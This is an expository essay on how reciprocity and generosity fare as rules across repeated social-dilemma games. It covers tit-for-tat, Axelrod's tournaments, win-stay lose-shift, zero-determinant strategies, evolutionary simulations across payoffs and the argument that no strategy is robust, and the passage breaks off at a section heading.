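# Reciprocity and generosity as learned rules that hold across reward structures

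## Repeated games, strategies and what a learned preference could be

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. In game theory, generosity means letting some defections go unpunished. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study both as rules for playing repeated games, which are simple mathematical models with exact payoffs. They often ask which rule does well in one such game. But a learning agent usually faces many games, which differ in partners, stakes and how long the relationship lasts. It can learn what works best in each game or apply one rule to all of them.

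An agent that has played thousands of games, most of them long, may come to return cooperation almost every time. Suppose its partner has just cooperated in a game that will probably end after the next move. Defecting would bring a slightly higher reward, since the partner will probably have no chance to respond. The agent will defect if it computes this gain, but if it cooperates as usual, an observer may wonder whether it has a preference for reciprocity or only a habit. We need some game theory to state that question precisely, and to ask whether agents learn such rules at all when their rewards vary.

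### The donation game and its neighbours

In the donation game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. If b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone cooperator loses 1 while the partner gains 3. Whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting, so two players who each follow their own interest end with 0 when they could have had 2 each.

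Game theorists give the four payoffs general names: the reward R for mutual cooperation, the temptation T for defecting alone, the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone, and the punishment P for mutual defection. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), and the donation game is the case with R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) point out in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that this game also satisfies R + P = T + S, which most prisoner's dilemmas do not. A player's total over many rounds therefore depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on the timing.

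A player can have two reasons to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), which brought these games into machine learning, calls them greed (T > R, so a cooperative partner is worth exploiting) and fear (P > S, so an uncooperative partner is worth guarding against). The prisoner's dilemma has both. The snowdrift game, also called chicken, has only greed. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would rather the other dug, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. The stag hunt has only fear. Two hunters need each other to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

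| Game | R | T | S | P | Reason to defect | Best reply in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | greed and fear | defect |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | greed | the opposite of the partner's move |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | fear | the same as the partner's move |

How well returning cooperation works depends on the game. In the stag hunt, it is the selfish best reply even in a single round. In a single round of snowdrift, the selfish best reply to cooperation is to defect. Returning cooperation may not be the best strategy in repeated snowdrift either, because two players can often do better by taking turns cooperating. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, shows that turn-taking beats steady cooperation in all but a small part of the range of snowdrift games. For example, if T in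 the table rises from 4 to 6, alternating players average 3.5 a round and steady cooperators average 3.

### Repetition and the c/b threshold

If both players know which round is the last, they have every reason to defect in it, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the first. Theorists usually avoid this by using a fixed continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that the game goes on after each round. Neither player then knows that a round is the last, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

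Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players each earn b − c in every round, for a total of (b − c)/(1 − δ). A player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns b once and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat therefore resists always-defect when (b − c)/(1 − δ) is at least b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is one third. At δ = 0.9, cooperators earn 20 points each and a defector earns 3. At δ = 0.2, cooperators earn 2.5 and a defector still earns 3, so an agent that keeps to tit-for-tat in this shorter game gives up half a point.

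How long a game must be depends on its payoffs. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* lists the repeated payoffs for arbitrary R, T, S and P. The same comparison using those payoffs gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) when T exceeds P. For the snowdrift game in the table, the threshold is a quarter.

Tit-for-tat retaliates against every defection, including accidental ones. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with a fixed probability q. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, derive that q must stay below 1 − c/(δb) to keep defectors from profiting. With δ = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive about 63 per cent of defections and an opponent who always defects will still get a lower payoff than one who cooperates.

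These are all memory-one strategies, which means the player's chance of cooperating depends only on the previous round. Each strategy has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table's headings give the player's own move first, then the partner's.

| Strategy | both cooperated | own C, partner D | own D, partner C | both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
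| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that gave a high payoff (T or R) and otherwise changes it. It is the only strategy in the table that depends on its own last move. The others are reactive, fully described by the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q is the degree of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has r = 1. Always-cooperate and always-defect both have r = 0, so a very cooperative player may not be reciprocating at all.

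Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use r to say exactly when cooperation pays. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, an agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, and its partner is reactive. The partner cooperates with probability q after a defection and with r more after a cooperation, so its own rate of cooperation is q + rx. The agent's payoff per round is what it receives less what it spends:

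b(q + rx) − cx = bq + (br − c)x.

The payoff rises with x if br exceeds c and falls if br is less than c, so cooperating increases the payoff against a partner whose degree of reciprocity, r, exceeds c/b.

Whether an agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting has little to do with how kind its partner is. For example, two partners might both cooperate 90 per cent of the time after the agent cooperates. The first cooperates 30 per cent of the time after a defection, so r = 0.6, and an agent with b = 3 and c = 1 earns 1.7 by always cooperating and 0.9 by always defecting. The second cooperates 70 per cent of the time after a defection, so r = 0.2, and the same agent earns 1.7 by always cooperating and 2.1 by always defecting. In a game that may stop, the partner's response comes a round later, and only if that round takes place, so the condition for cooperation to earn more becomes δr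 > c/b. This is the threshold for tit-for-tat when r = 1 and the limit on generosity when r = 1 − q.

The formula makes it hard to explain reciprocity by its payoff. The payoff is linear in x, so the agent does best at one end of x's range. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) relies on the general result that, in games with additive payoffs like this one, some unconditional strategy is always a best reply to a reactive partner. An agent that knows its partner's p and q therefore never needs to reciprocate. It can only have a reason to reciprocate if it is uncertain about the partner or if the partner adapts to it.

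### Equilibrium and evolutionary stability

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has one, mutual defection. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) lists the equilibria without randomisation for the other two games. In snowdrift, one player cooperates and the other defects, while in the stag hunt both cooperate or both defect. Repetition adds many more equilibria, and the folk theorem gives a rough idea of how many. For the indefinitely repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the theorem of Lesigang and colleagues identifies three families of reactive strategies that are equilibria when both players use the same strategy. Strategies with p = 1 and q no higher than two thirds cooperate with each other. Strategies with q = 0 and p no higher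 than one third defect. Strategies with p − q exactly one third give the partner the same payoff whatever the partner does.

Evolutionary stability is a stricter test, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised for populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if, against every rival, it either earns more against itself than the rival earns against it, or earns the same and does better against the rival than the rival does against itself. Tit-for-tat fails this test because, in a population that makes no mistakes, it and always-cooperate both earn b − c against everyone, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. Glynatsi and colleagues found this kind of cycle in their simulations, where near-copies of tit-for-tat displaced defectors,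 generosity drifted upwards past the limit, and defectors returned.

### Three ways of learning

Neither definition covers how a player acquires its strategy. In learning by selection, strategies that earn more become more common. In the standard equation, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the average. Simulations often use imitation instead. An individual compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population, is more likely to copy that member's strategy the better it has done, and occasionally tries a strategy at random. Neither process requires individuals to understand why a strategy works. With b/c = 3, Glynatsi and colleagues obtained cooperation in 52 per cent of moves when individuals compared average payoffs, and in 37 per cent when they compared only payoffs from the last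 round.

In gradient ascent, a learner repeatedly makes the small change to its own probabilities that would raise its payoff fastest, instead of copying others. This doesn't always increase cooperation, even when b is much larger than c. LaPorte and colleagues checked 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies in populations that change this way, with b ten times c, and at 3,269 of them all four cooperation probabilities were falling. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 reactive learners with c/b = 1/2, all selfish and looking no further ahead than the next step. The learners ended at always-defect when they all learned at the same speed, but near generous tit-for-tat when their speeds differed widely. In the second case, slow learners still had a high p after forgiveness had collapsed everywhere, which made it profitable for the others to cooperate with them.

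A reinforcement learner acts, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy (the mapping from observations to actions) to make better-rewarded actions more likely. When the policy is a neural network, the adjustment changes the network's weights. Because the learner uses observed rewards rather than a formula for its payoff, it can handle settings too complicated for a payoff table, where cooperation is a long course of action. In Cleanup, one of the environments in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, agents earn a point for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing unless somebody spends time clearing waste from a river, which earns nothing. Researchers call such an environment a sequential social dilemma. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) defines cooperation and defection in these dilemmas as sets of policies, and requires the average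 rewards when these policies meet to satisfy the same kind of inequalities as R, T, S and P.

### What "prefers reciprocity" can mean

Suppose an agent, however it learned, returns cooperation in the short game with δ = 0.2, where defecting would have earned it half a point more. Saying that it "prefers reciprocity" may then only describe its policy of returning cooperation across a wide range of games. Tit-for-tat, which fits in two lines of code, prefers reciprocity in this sense. So does a network that cooperates in the short game only because it never learned to account for the continuation probability.

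The phrase may also describe the agent's utility, meaning what it values. Such an agent can know that defection brings 3 points and cooperation 2.5, and still cooperate because it values returning cooperation in itself. Suppose each returned cooperation is worth a bonus of m points to it. The game lasts 1.25 rounds on average, so the bonus outweighs the lost half point once m exceeds 0.4. An agent with this preference should stop reciprocating when cooperation loses it too many points, while an agent acting from habit may continue regardless. Some economists go further and model selection as acting on such utilities instead of on moves.

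A meta-preference is a preference about what sort of agent to be. Suppose an agent can choose, before any game begins, whether to play as a reciprocator or as a calculator that defects whenever defecting earns it more points. If it chooses to be a reciprocator, it has a meta-preference for reciprocity, though it may value nothing except points. A selfish agent has good reason to choose this if partners can recognise calculators and refuse to cooperate with them. An agent can also value reciprocity in every game it plays without having any preference about its own values.

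Researchers hold four views on how one rule can carry across games. Many evolutionary game theorists hold that reciprocity succeeds across games because a strategy that starts by cooperating, retaliates and then forgives does well under many payoffs and against many partners. Others in the field reply that no strategy is robust, because each one fails against some mix of partners or under some change in the payoffs. A third view traces the rule to the agent's limits. If an agent cannot tell its games apart, or can do so only with effort, one rule that does well on average beats trying to fit each game. A fourth view is that the agent carries over a concern for how its cooperative partners fare, and that the rule is a by-product of this concern.

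## The view that reciprocity succeeds across games

The evidence for this view begins with two computer tournaments. In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs that would play it. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the program with the most points overall won. Two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each from their match. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match.

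Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint the full scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* The eight "nice" programs, which were never the first to defect, took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs all scored close to 600 against each other, so their order depended mostly on how they did against two programs that were not nice. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of those two, and no other nice program did as well against both.

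For the second tournament, Axelrod gave entrants an analysis of the first and stopped telling them how long a match would last, so nobody could plan a defection for the final round. Tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63.

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". A nice program doesn't start avoidable conflicts. Retaliation makes continued defection unprofitable, and forgiveness lets cooperation resume. Clarity lets a partner recognize the strategy and see that cooperation is worthwhile. None of these reasons refers to particular payoffs or opponents, so if they are right, a strategy with these properties should do well in many games.

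### Changing the entrants

A tournament result depends on who enters. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the entries in the second tournament predicted its overall score almost perfectly, so a different mix of those five types could have changed the ranking. To test how far the result depends on the mix, Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the original Fortran programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it also breaks out of cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with partners that seem random or hostile.

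Knight and colleagues then took 209 strategies from a modern library and worked out what would have happened if Axelrod had received one, two, three or four of them as extra entries. They covered every combination, which came to more than 78 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85 per cent of those with one extra entry, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four.

These figures are impressive, but the original field suited tit-for-tat. Its entrants knew how the first tournament had ended, and many wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated with it. About 75 per cent of all moves were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament, tit-for-tat did not reach the top 16. Most of the leaders were programs trained by an algorithm, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. In an earlier tournament of 176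 strategies, described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

The evidence is stronger for nice, retaliating strategies as a family than for tit-for-tat itself. Rapoport and colleagues rescored the first tournament as a group stage followed by a final, using each of the 756,756 ways to draw the groups. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of the rescored tournaments, while the eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent.

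### Recovering from mistakes

People and animals sometimes make moves by mistake, which the programs in Axelrod's tournaments never did. A single mistake is enough to spoil cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. In the table below, player A defects by accident in round 3 (in bold).

| Both players use | Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A | C | C | **D** | C | D | C | D |
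| | B | C | C | C | D | C | D | C |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B forgives | A | C | C | **D** | C | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | A | C | C | **D** | D | C | C | C |
| | B | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In round 4, A copies B's cooperation while B copies A's defection. They swap roles in round 5 and keep alternating until one of them makes another mistake. With b = 3 and c = 1, each now earns 1 per round on average instead of 2. The next mistake is as likely to leave them both defecting as to bring them back to cooperation.

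The earlier formula for a reactive player's rate of cooperation, q + rx, gives the long-run effect of mistakes. Two copies of one strategy cooperate at the same rate x, so x = q + rx, which gives x = q/(1 − r). If one move in a hundred goes wrong, tit-for-tat in practice has p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, and x is one half. It is still one half if mistakes are a thousand times rarer, because rarer mistakes take longer both to disrupt cooperation and to restore it.

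In 1992, Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed a remedy called generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or two thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. If A defects by mistake, B still cooperates two times out of three, and the defections end there. If B retaliates, A forgives with the same probability. Each mistake causes half a retaliatory defection on average, so when one move in a hundred goes wrong, two such players cooperate about 98.5 per cent of the time. The probability 1 − c/b is the previous section's limit on forgiveness for a game that goes on indefinitely.

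Win-stay, lose-shift, which Nowak and Sigmund promoted in 1993, recovers from mistakes without randomness. A's mistaken defection earns it the high payoff T, so it defects again, while B earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P, so both switch, and cooperation resumes in round 5. With the same error rate, two of these players cooperate about 97 per cent of the time. The strategy also keeps out the unconditional cooperators that can spread among tit-for-tat players. When a win-stay, lose-shift player defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns T and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators do worse.

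The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it tries cooperating with an unconditional defector every second round. The defector earns b/2 per round on average, while a cooperative partner earns b − c, so win-stay, lose-shift can resist defectors only if b is at least 2c. This fits the results of *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016), in which populations evolved with different costs of cooperation. When costs were small, win-stay, lose-shift worked best among memory-one strategies, and generous tit-for-tat raised cooperation when players could respond only to the partner's last move. When costs were large, memory-one players could sometimes cooperate more if their strategies included some randomness.

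*Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer strategy that extends the same idea to games where cooperation requires a large sacrifice. The player counts the rounds in which both players make the same move, and cooperates only when the count has reached a threshold. If the moves then differ, the count returns to zero, so a mistake leads to several rounds of mutual defection before both players cooperate again. With a threshold of one, the strategy is the same as win-stay, lose-shift except that it opens with a defection.

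Zhang and colleagues prove that their strategy is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least c/(b − c). A threshold of one again requires b ≥ 2c. If b is only 1.2 times c, the threshold must be at least five. This is good evidence that one design for reciprocity can work in any donation game, provided the length of the punishment suits the payoffs.

### Why generous strategies replace extortionate ones

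Strategies also have to survive in populations where greedier ones appear. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered zero-determinant strategies, which fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the partner does. Some are extortionate, meaning the partner can gain only if the extortioner gains more. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin studied a generous counterpart, in which a player accepts a bigger loss than its partner if cooperation breaks down.

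Both relations use a number χ between 0 and 1. Against an extortioner, a partner earns χ times what the extortioner earns. Against a generous player, a partner's shortfall from the payoff for mutual cooperation is χ times the generous player's own shortfall. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and take an extortioner with χ = 1/2 and a generous player with χ = 3/4. Solving the two relations together gives these payoffs per round:

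| Payoff to | against a generous player | against an extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| Generous player | 2 | 0.4 |
| Extortioner | 0.8 | 0 |

An extortioner earns twice as much as a generous player when they meet. But generous players earn 2 from each other, while extortioners earn nothing from each other because neither will let the other have the larger share. Against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so in a large population generous players earn more on average however common each strategy is. In a population of one extortioner and one generous player, the extortioner earns more because they play only each other. With these payoffs, a single generous player in a group of four earns more than the average extortioner.

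Generosity has to be limited. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection doesn't favour its replacement by any rival. When selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of N is robust if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is close to one half when N is large. A robust generous player may therefore lose up to about twice as much as its partner when cooperation fails.

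Under this condition, generous tit-for-tat must forgive less than (b − c)/(2b + c) of defections in a large population. With b = 3 and c = 1, the limit is about 29 per cent, less than half the two thirds that Nowak and Sigmund's formula allows. The condition on χ is the same in every donation game, but the forgiveness it permits changes with the payoffs. The limit is about 43 per cent when b is ten times c and 12.5 per cent when b is one and a half times c.

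Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations with b = 3 and c = 1. When they allowed only zero-determinant strategies, populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift also did well, but it is not robust, and they found a strategy that selection favours as its replacement.

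### What wins across thousands of tournaments

Simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma usually include only a few chosen strategies or only those with short memories. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, used 195 strategies and about 45,600 tournaments. For each tournament they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random and had them play matches of fixed length, with mistakes, with random endings, and with both mistakes and random endings. Their main results cover only tournaments where the chance of a mistake or of the match ending was at most one in ten.

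No strategy did well in all of these conditions, but the best ones shared some traits, including several that Axelrod had recommended. Being nice helped when there were no mistakes or when matches were long. Returning both cooperation and defection also helped, with quick retaliation in short matches and more generosity where mistakes occurred. Axelrod had also advised players not to envy a partner's score or be too clever, but the winners were slightly envious and often complicated. They also adapted to their surroundings, and did best when they cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

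Tit-for-tat did respectably but not outstandingly in ordinary tournaments. Its median position was about a third of the way down the field in an earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020). Ten of the 15 best strategies in those tournaments came from a project that had trained them against the same library of opponents, which gave them an advantage they might lose against unfamiliar partners.

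The earlier version also shows how much reciprocity depends on the length of the game. With Axelrod's payoffs, tit-for-tat resists always-defect as long as the continuation probability is at least 0.5. But in Glynatsi and Knight's tournaments, always-defect and similar strategies were dominant once that probability fell to about 0.9. This is probably because the 0.5 threshold applies to a partner who retaliates, and many of the entrants were easier to exploit. A strategy that does well among reciprocators may therefore need longer games to do well in a mixed field.

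All of these tournaments used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so we can learn a great deal from them about changes in partners, mistakes and game length, but very little about changes in payoffs.

### Evolution across the payoff plane

Nowak varied the payoffs directly. He rescaled each game so that each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets u and the other gets 1 + v. Each game is then a point on a plane with axes u and v. Prisoner's dilemmas have negative u and positive v, snowdrift games have both positive, and stag hunts have both negative. Harmony games, in which cooperating is better whatever the partner does, have positive u and negative v.

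Below the line u + v = 1, two players earn most by cooperating in every round, while above it they earn most by taking turns to defect. The games from the previous section fall on the plane as follows.

| Game | u | v | u + v | Most profitable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3 and c = 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | steady cooperation |
| Stag hunt | −3 | −1 | −4 | steady cooperation |
| Snowdrift, T = 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | steady cooperation |
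| Snowdrift, T = 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/3 | taking turns |

Nowak ran the same evolutionary process for each of 289 games on a grid, with u and v both between −8 and 8. In each generation, every member of a population of 1,000 picks one partner at random for an infinitely repeated game, so the average member plays two games. Each member then has a 0.01 probability of adopting a new random strategy, which makes about ten mutants per generation. Otherwise, it may imitate another member, by the payoff comparison described earlier. Each cooperation probability in a new random strategy has a one-in-three chance of being almost 0 and a one-in-three chance of being almost 1, because the most effective strategies tend to have such values.

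Memory-two strategies assign a probability of cooperating to each of the 16 possible outcomes of the last two rounds. Populations using them reached the maximum payoff in all 289 games, averaged over ten runs of each. Populations using memory-one strategies also reached it in every prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony game, but not in most snowdrift games. The results depended heavily on population size and mutation rate. In populations of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. In larger populations, cooperation survived even in donation games where its cost was 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

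Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. A population of defectors can recover only when strategies like tit-for-tat appear, and more mutation makes them appear sooner. In a donation game with c/b = 0.95, higher mutation cut the average spell of defection from around 100,000 generations to a few hundred. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators slowly become too lenient, which leads to the cycles described earlier. In a large population, a steady supply of mutants maintains enough different strategies to slow this drift. The longest spells of cooperation in populations of 1,000 lasted about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when mutation was very rare. In populations of 100, more mutation only shortened the spells of cooperation.

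These results are strong evidence that evolution can solve social dilemmas without help from favourable payoffs, but they depend on how new strategies arise. When Nowak drew mutants evenly from all possible strategies, many games stayed below maximum payoff. The games were also long. The results changed little when Nowak repeated the experiment with games that could end, but those games had only a 0.001 chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 1,000 rounds on average.

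### The trap in snowdrift games

Memory-one strategies fail in many snowdrift games because there are two ways to take turns. Players can swap roles after every round, or they can hold their roles for a long time, with one cooperating and the other defecting, until an occasional mistake lets them draw roles again. Both methods can give the maximum payoff when u + v is above 1, but only swapping is stable.

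In a game with u = 2 and v = 3, a lone defector earns 4, a lone cooperator 2, two cooperators 1 each and two defectors nothing. Two players who share the roles fairly average 3 per round. Under the efficient holding strategy, each player chooses at random after the two make the same move and repeats their own move after the two make different ones. A mutant that always defects after matching moves is more likely to end up as the defector and earn 4, so it spreads. Once everyone plays this way, two defecting players keep defecting until one cooperates by mistake. They then hold unequal roles until another mistake returns them to mutual defection. They earn nothing in about half their rounds, so the average payoff falls to about 1.5.

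Swapping would give twice the payoff, but it can't invade once the population has settled on this kind of holding. Holding also has an early advantage because it earns slightly more than swapping against random memory-one strategies. When Nowak started populations with swapping strategies, they reached the maximum payoff and stayed there, which showed that the necessary memory-one strategies exist. With memory-two strategies there are many stable ways both to swap and to hold at maximum payoff, so evolution finds one of them.

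The trap covers less of ordinary snowdrift than this might suggest. In Nowak's simulations, it occurs where u is greater than 1, which means that cooperating alone gives a higher payoff than cooperating together. That isn't true of the two drivers, who would each rather share the digging than do it all. With T = 6, their game has u = 1/3, and memory-one strategies learn to swap.

### One process, different winners

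Nowak evolved a new population for each game, and different strategies won. When u + v was below 1, the memory-two winners kept cooperating after mutual cooperation and could recover from mistakes. When u + v was above 1, the winners usually alternated and could correct mistakes in the alternation. Two alternators in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 would each average 1 per round instead of 2. Two steady cooperators would also fall short of the maximum in the snowdrift game with T = 6.

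The process of mutation and copying generalised across the games in this experiment, finding a suitable strategy for each when given a million generations. An agent that carries one rule into every game cannot evolve a new one each time. The result partly supports a shared rule for the games below the line, since the winners there were all nice and able to correct mistakes. But Nowak did not test the winner from one of these games in the others, and strategies that share those two traits can still differ in how long they punish and how much they forgive.

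## The view that no strategy is robust

Other game theorists have a more basic objection to the first view. They argue that any strategy can eventually be displaced, even in a single game with fixed payoffs, though they accept that nice, retaliating strategies often do well. If they are right, much of a rule's success in a population depends on which other strategies are present.

### Why the folk theorem leaves the outcome open

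García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma. If the probability of another round is high enough, any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the payoff for mutual defection can arise in a Nash equilibrium.

The proof relies on threats. Suppose that in the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, player B cooperates every round while player A cooperates only every second round. A averages 2.5 points per round and B averages 0.5. If either departs from this pattern, the other defects for ever. B is most tempted to defect in a round when A is due to cooperate. Defecting then would earn B 3 points and nothing afterwards, while keeping to the pattern earns about 5.8 points over the rest of the game. A has even less reason to depart, so this very unequal arrangement is an equilibrium.

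Equal sharing and permanent defection are both equilibria of the repeated game. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* points out that one player earns more than the other in most of the equilibria that repetition adds. The folk theorem therefore shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't predict that they will. Longer games make tit-for-tat viable, but Wolfe and Plotkin note that the whole set of equilibria also grows as the game lengthens.

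### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

The test of evolutionary stability might have picked out one equilibrium. In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded that tit-for-tat was evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, replied that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable if the future matters enough.

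The argument depends on how strategies would respond to moves that nobody makes. When everyone uses the same pure strategy and nobody makes mistakes, every game follows the same course. A mutant that differs from the residents only in how it responds to some other course of play therefore earns exactly what they earn. If a second mutant departs from the usual course, then cooperates with the first mutant but defects against residents, the first mutant earns more than the residents and spreads. The first mutant may have to give up c in one round to show that it is different, so the game must be likely enough to continue for the later rewards to make up for the loss.

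For tit-for-tat, the first mutant can be tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The second can be suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, their total payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against tit-for-two-tats | against suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
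| Tit-for-two-tats | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 11.1 | 21 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat answers a suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then take turns retaliating. Tit-for-two-tats ignores that defection, and both players cooperate from then on. It therefore does better than tit-for-tat whenever a few suspicious players are present. In any donation game, this is true whenever δ is greater than c/b, the same condition that makes tit-for-tat worth playing.

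Mistakes weaken this argument because they make every sequence of moves occur occasionally, so a mutant that responds differently to one of them earns a different payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every sequence of moves. Win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition when b = 3, c = 1 and δ is above one half. If a player defects when it should cooperate, it gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round, when both players defect. If it cooperates when it should defect, it loses a point and delays the return to cooperation. But always-defect meets the condition in every donation game, so mistakes can make cooperation stable without making it more likely than defection.

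### Indirect invasion and the resulting cycles

A tit-for-tat population can also collapse without any suspicious players, through the drift to unconditional cooperation described earlier. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because always-defect could not have invaded without that drift. In the same game, a defector earns 3 points from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator, while these players earn 20 from each other. If a share x of the population cooperates unconditionally, a defector averages 3 + 27x, which exceeds 20 once x passes 63 per cent. The limit on forgiveness for this game is also 63 per cent, because a defector does equally well whether every partner forgives 63 per cent of defections or 63 per cent of partners forgive all of them.

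Defection does not last forever either. A lone tit-for-tat player does slightly worse than the defectors around it, but if tit-for-tat players happen to exceed about 6 per cent of the population, they earn enough from each other to take over.

García and van Veelen report a theorem that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded indirectly. The theorem places no limit on a strategy's memory or computation, so it applies to more sophisticated reciprocators too. In their simulations, indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the changes from one prevalent strategy to another in populations above 500. This makes sense because a strategy that does worse than the residents has little chance of taking over a large population by luck.

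In 2010 Lorens Imhof and Nowak studied the cycles among reactive strategies. They drew each mutant from the whole range of strategies and let it take over with a probability that depended on payoffs and population size. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* describes this process. Populations reached generous tit-for-tat but did not stay there, and kept moving between cooperation and defection.

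How long each phase lasts depends on how individuals compare their success. In simulations with b/c = 10, Glynatsi and colleagues found that an average of 159 mutants appeared before one replaced always-defect when individuals compared their average payoffs, and 798 when they compared only their last payoff. The game and the available strategies were the same, but the share of cooperative moves was 98 per cent with average payoffs and 51 per cent with last payoffs.

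### Extortion

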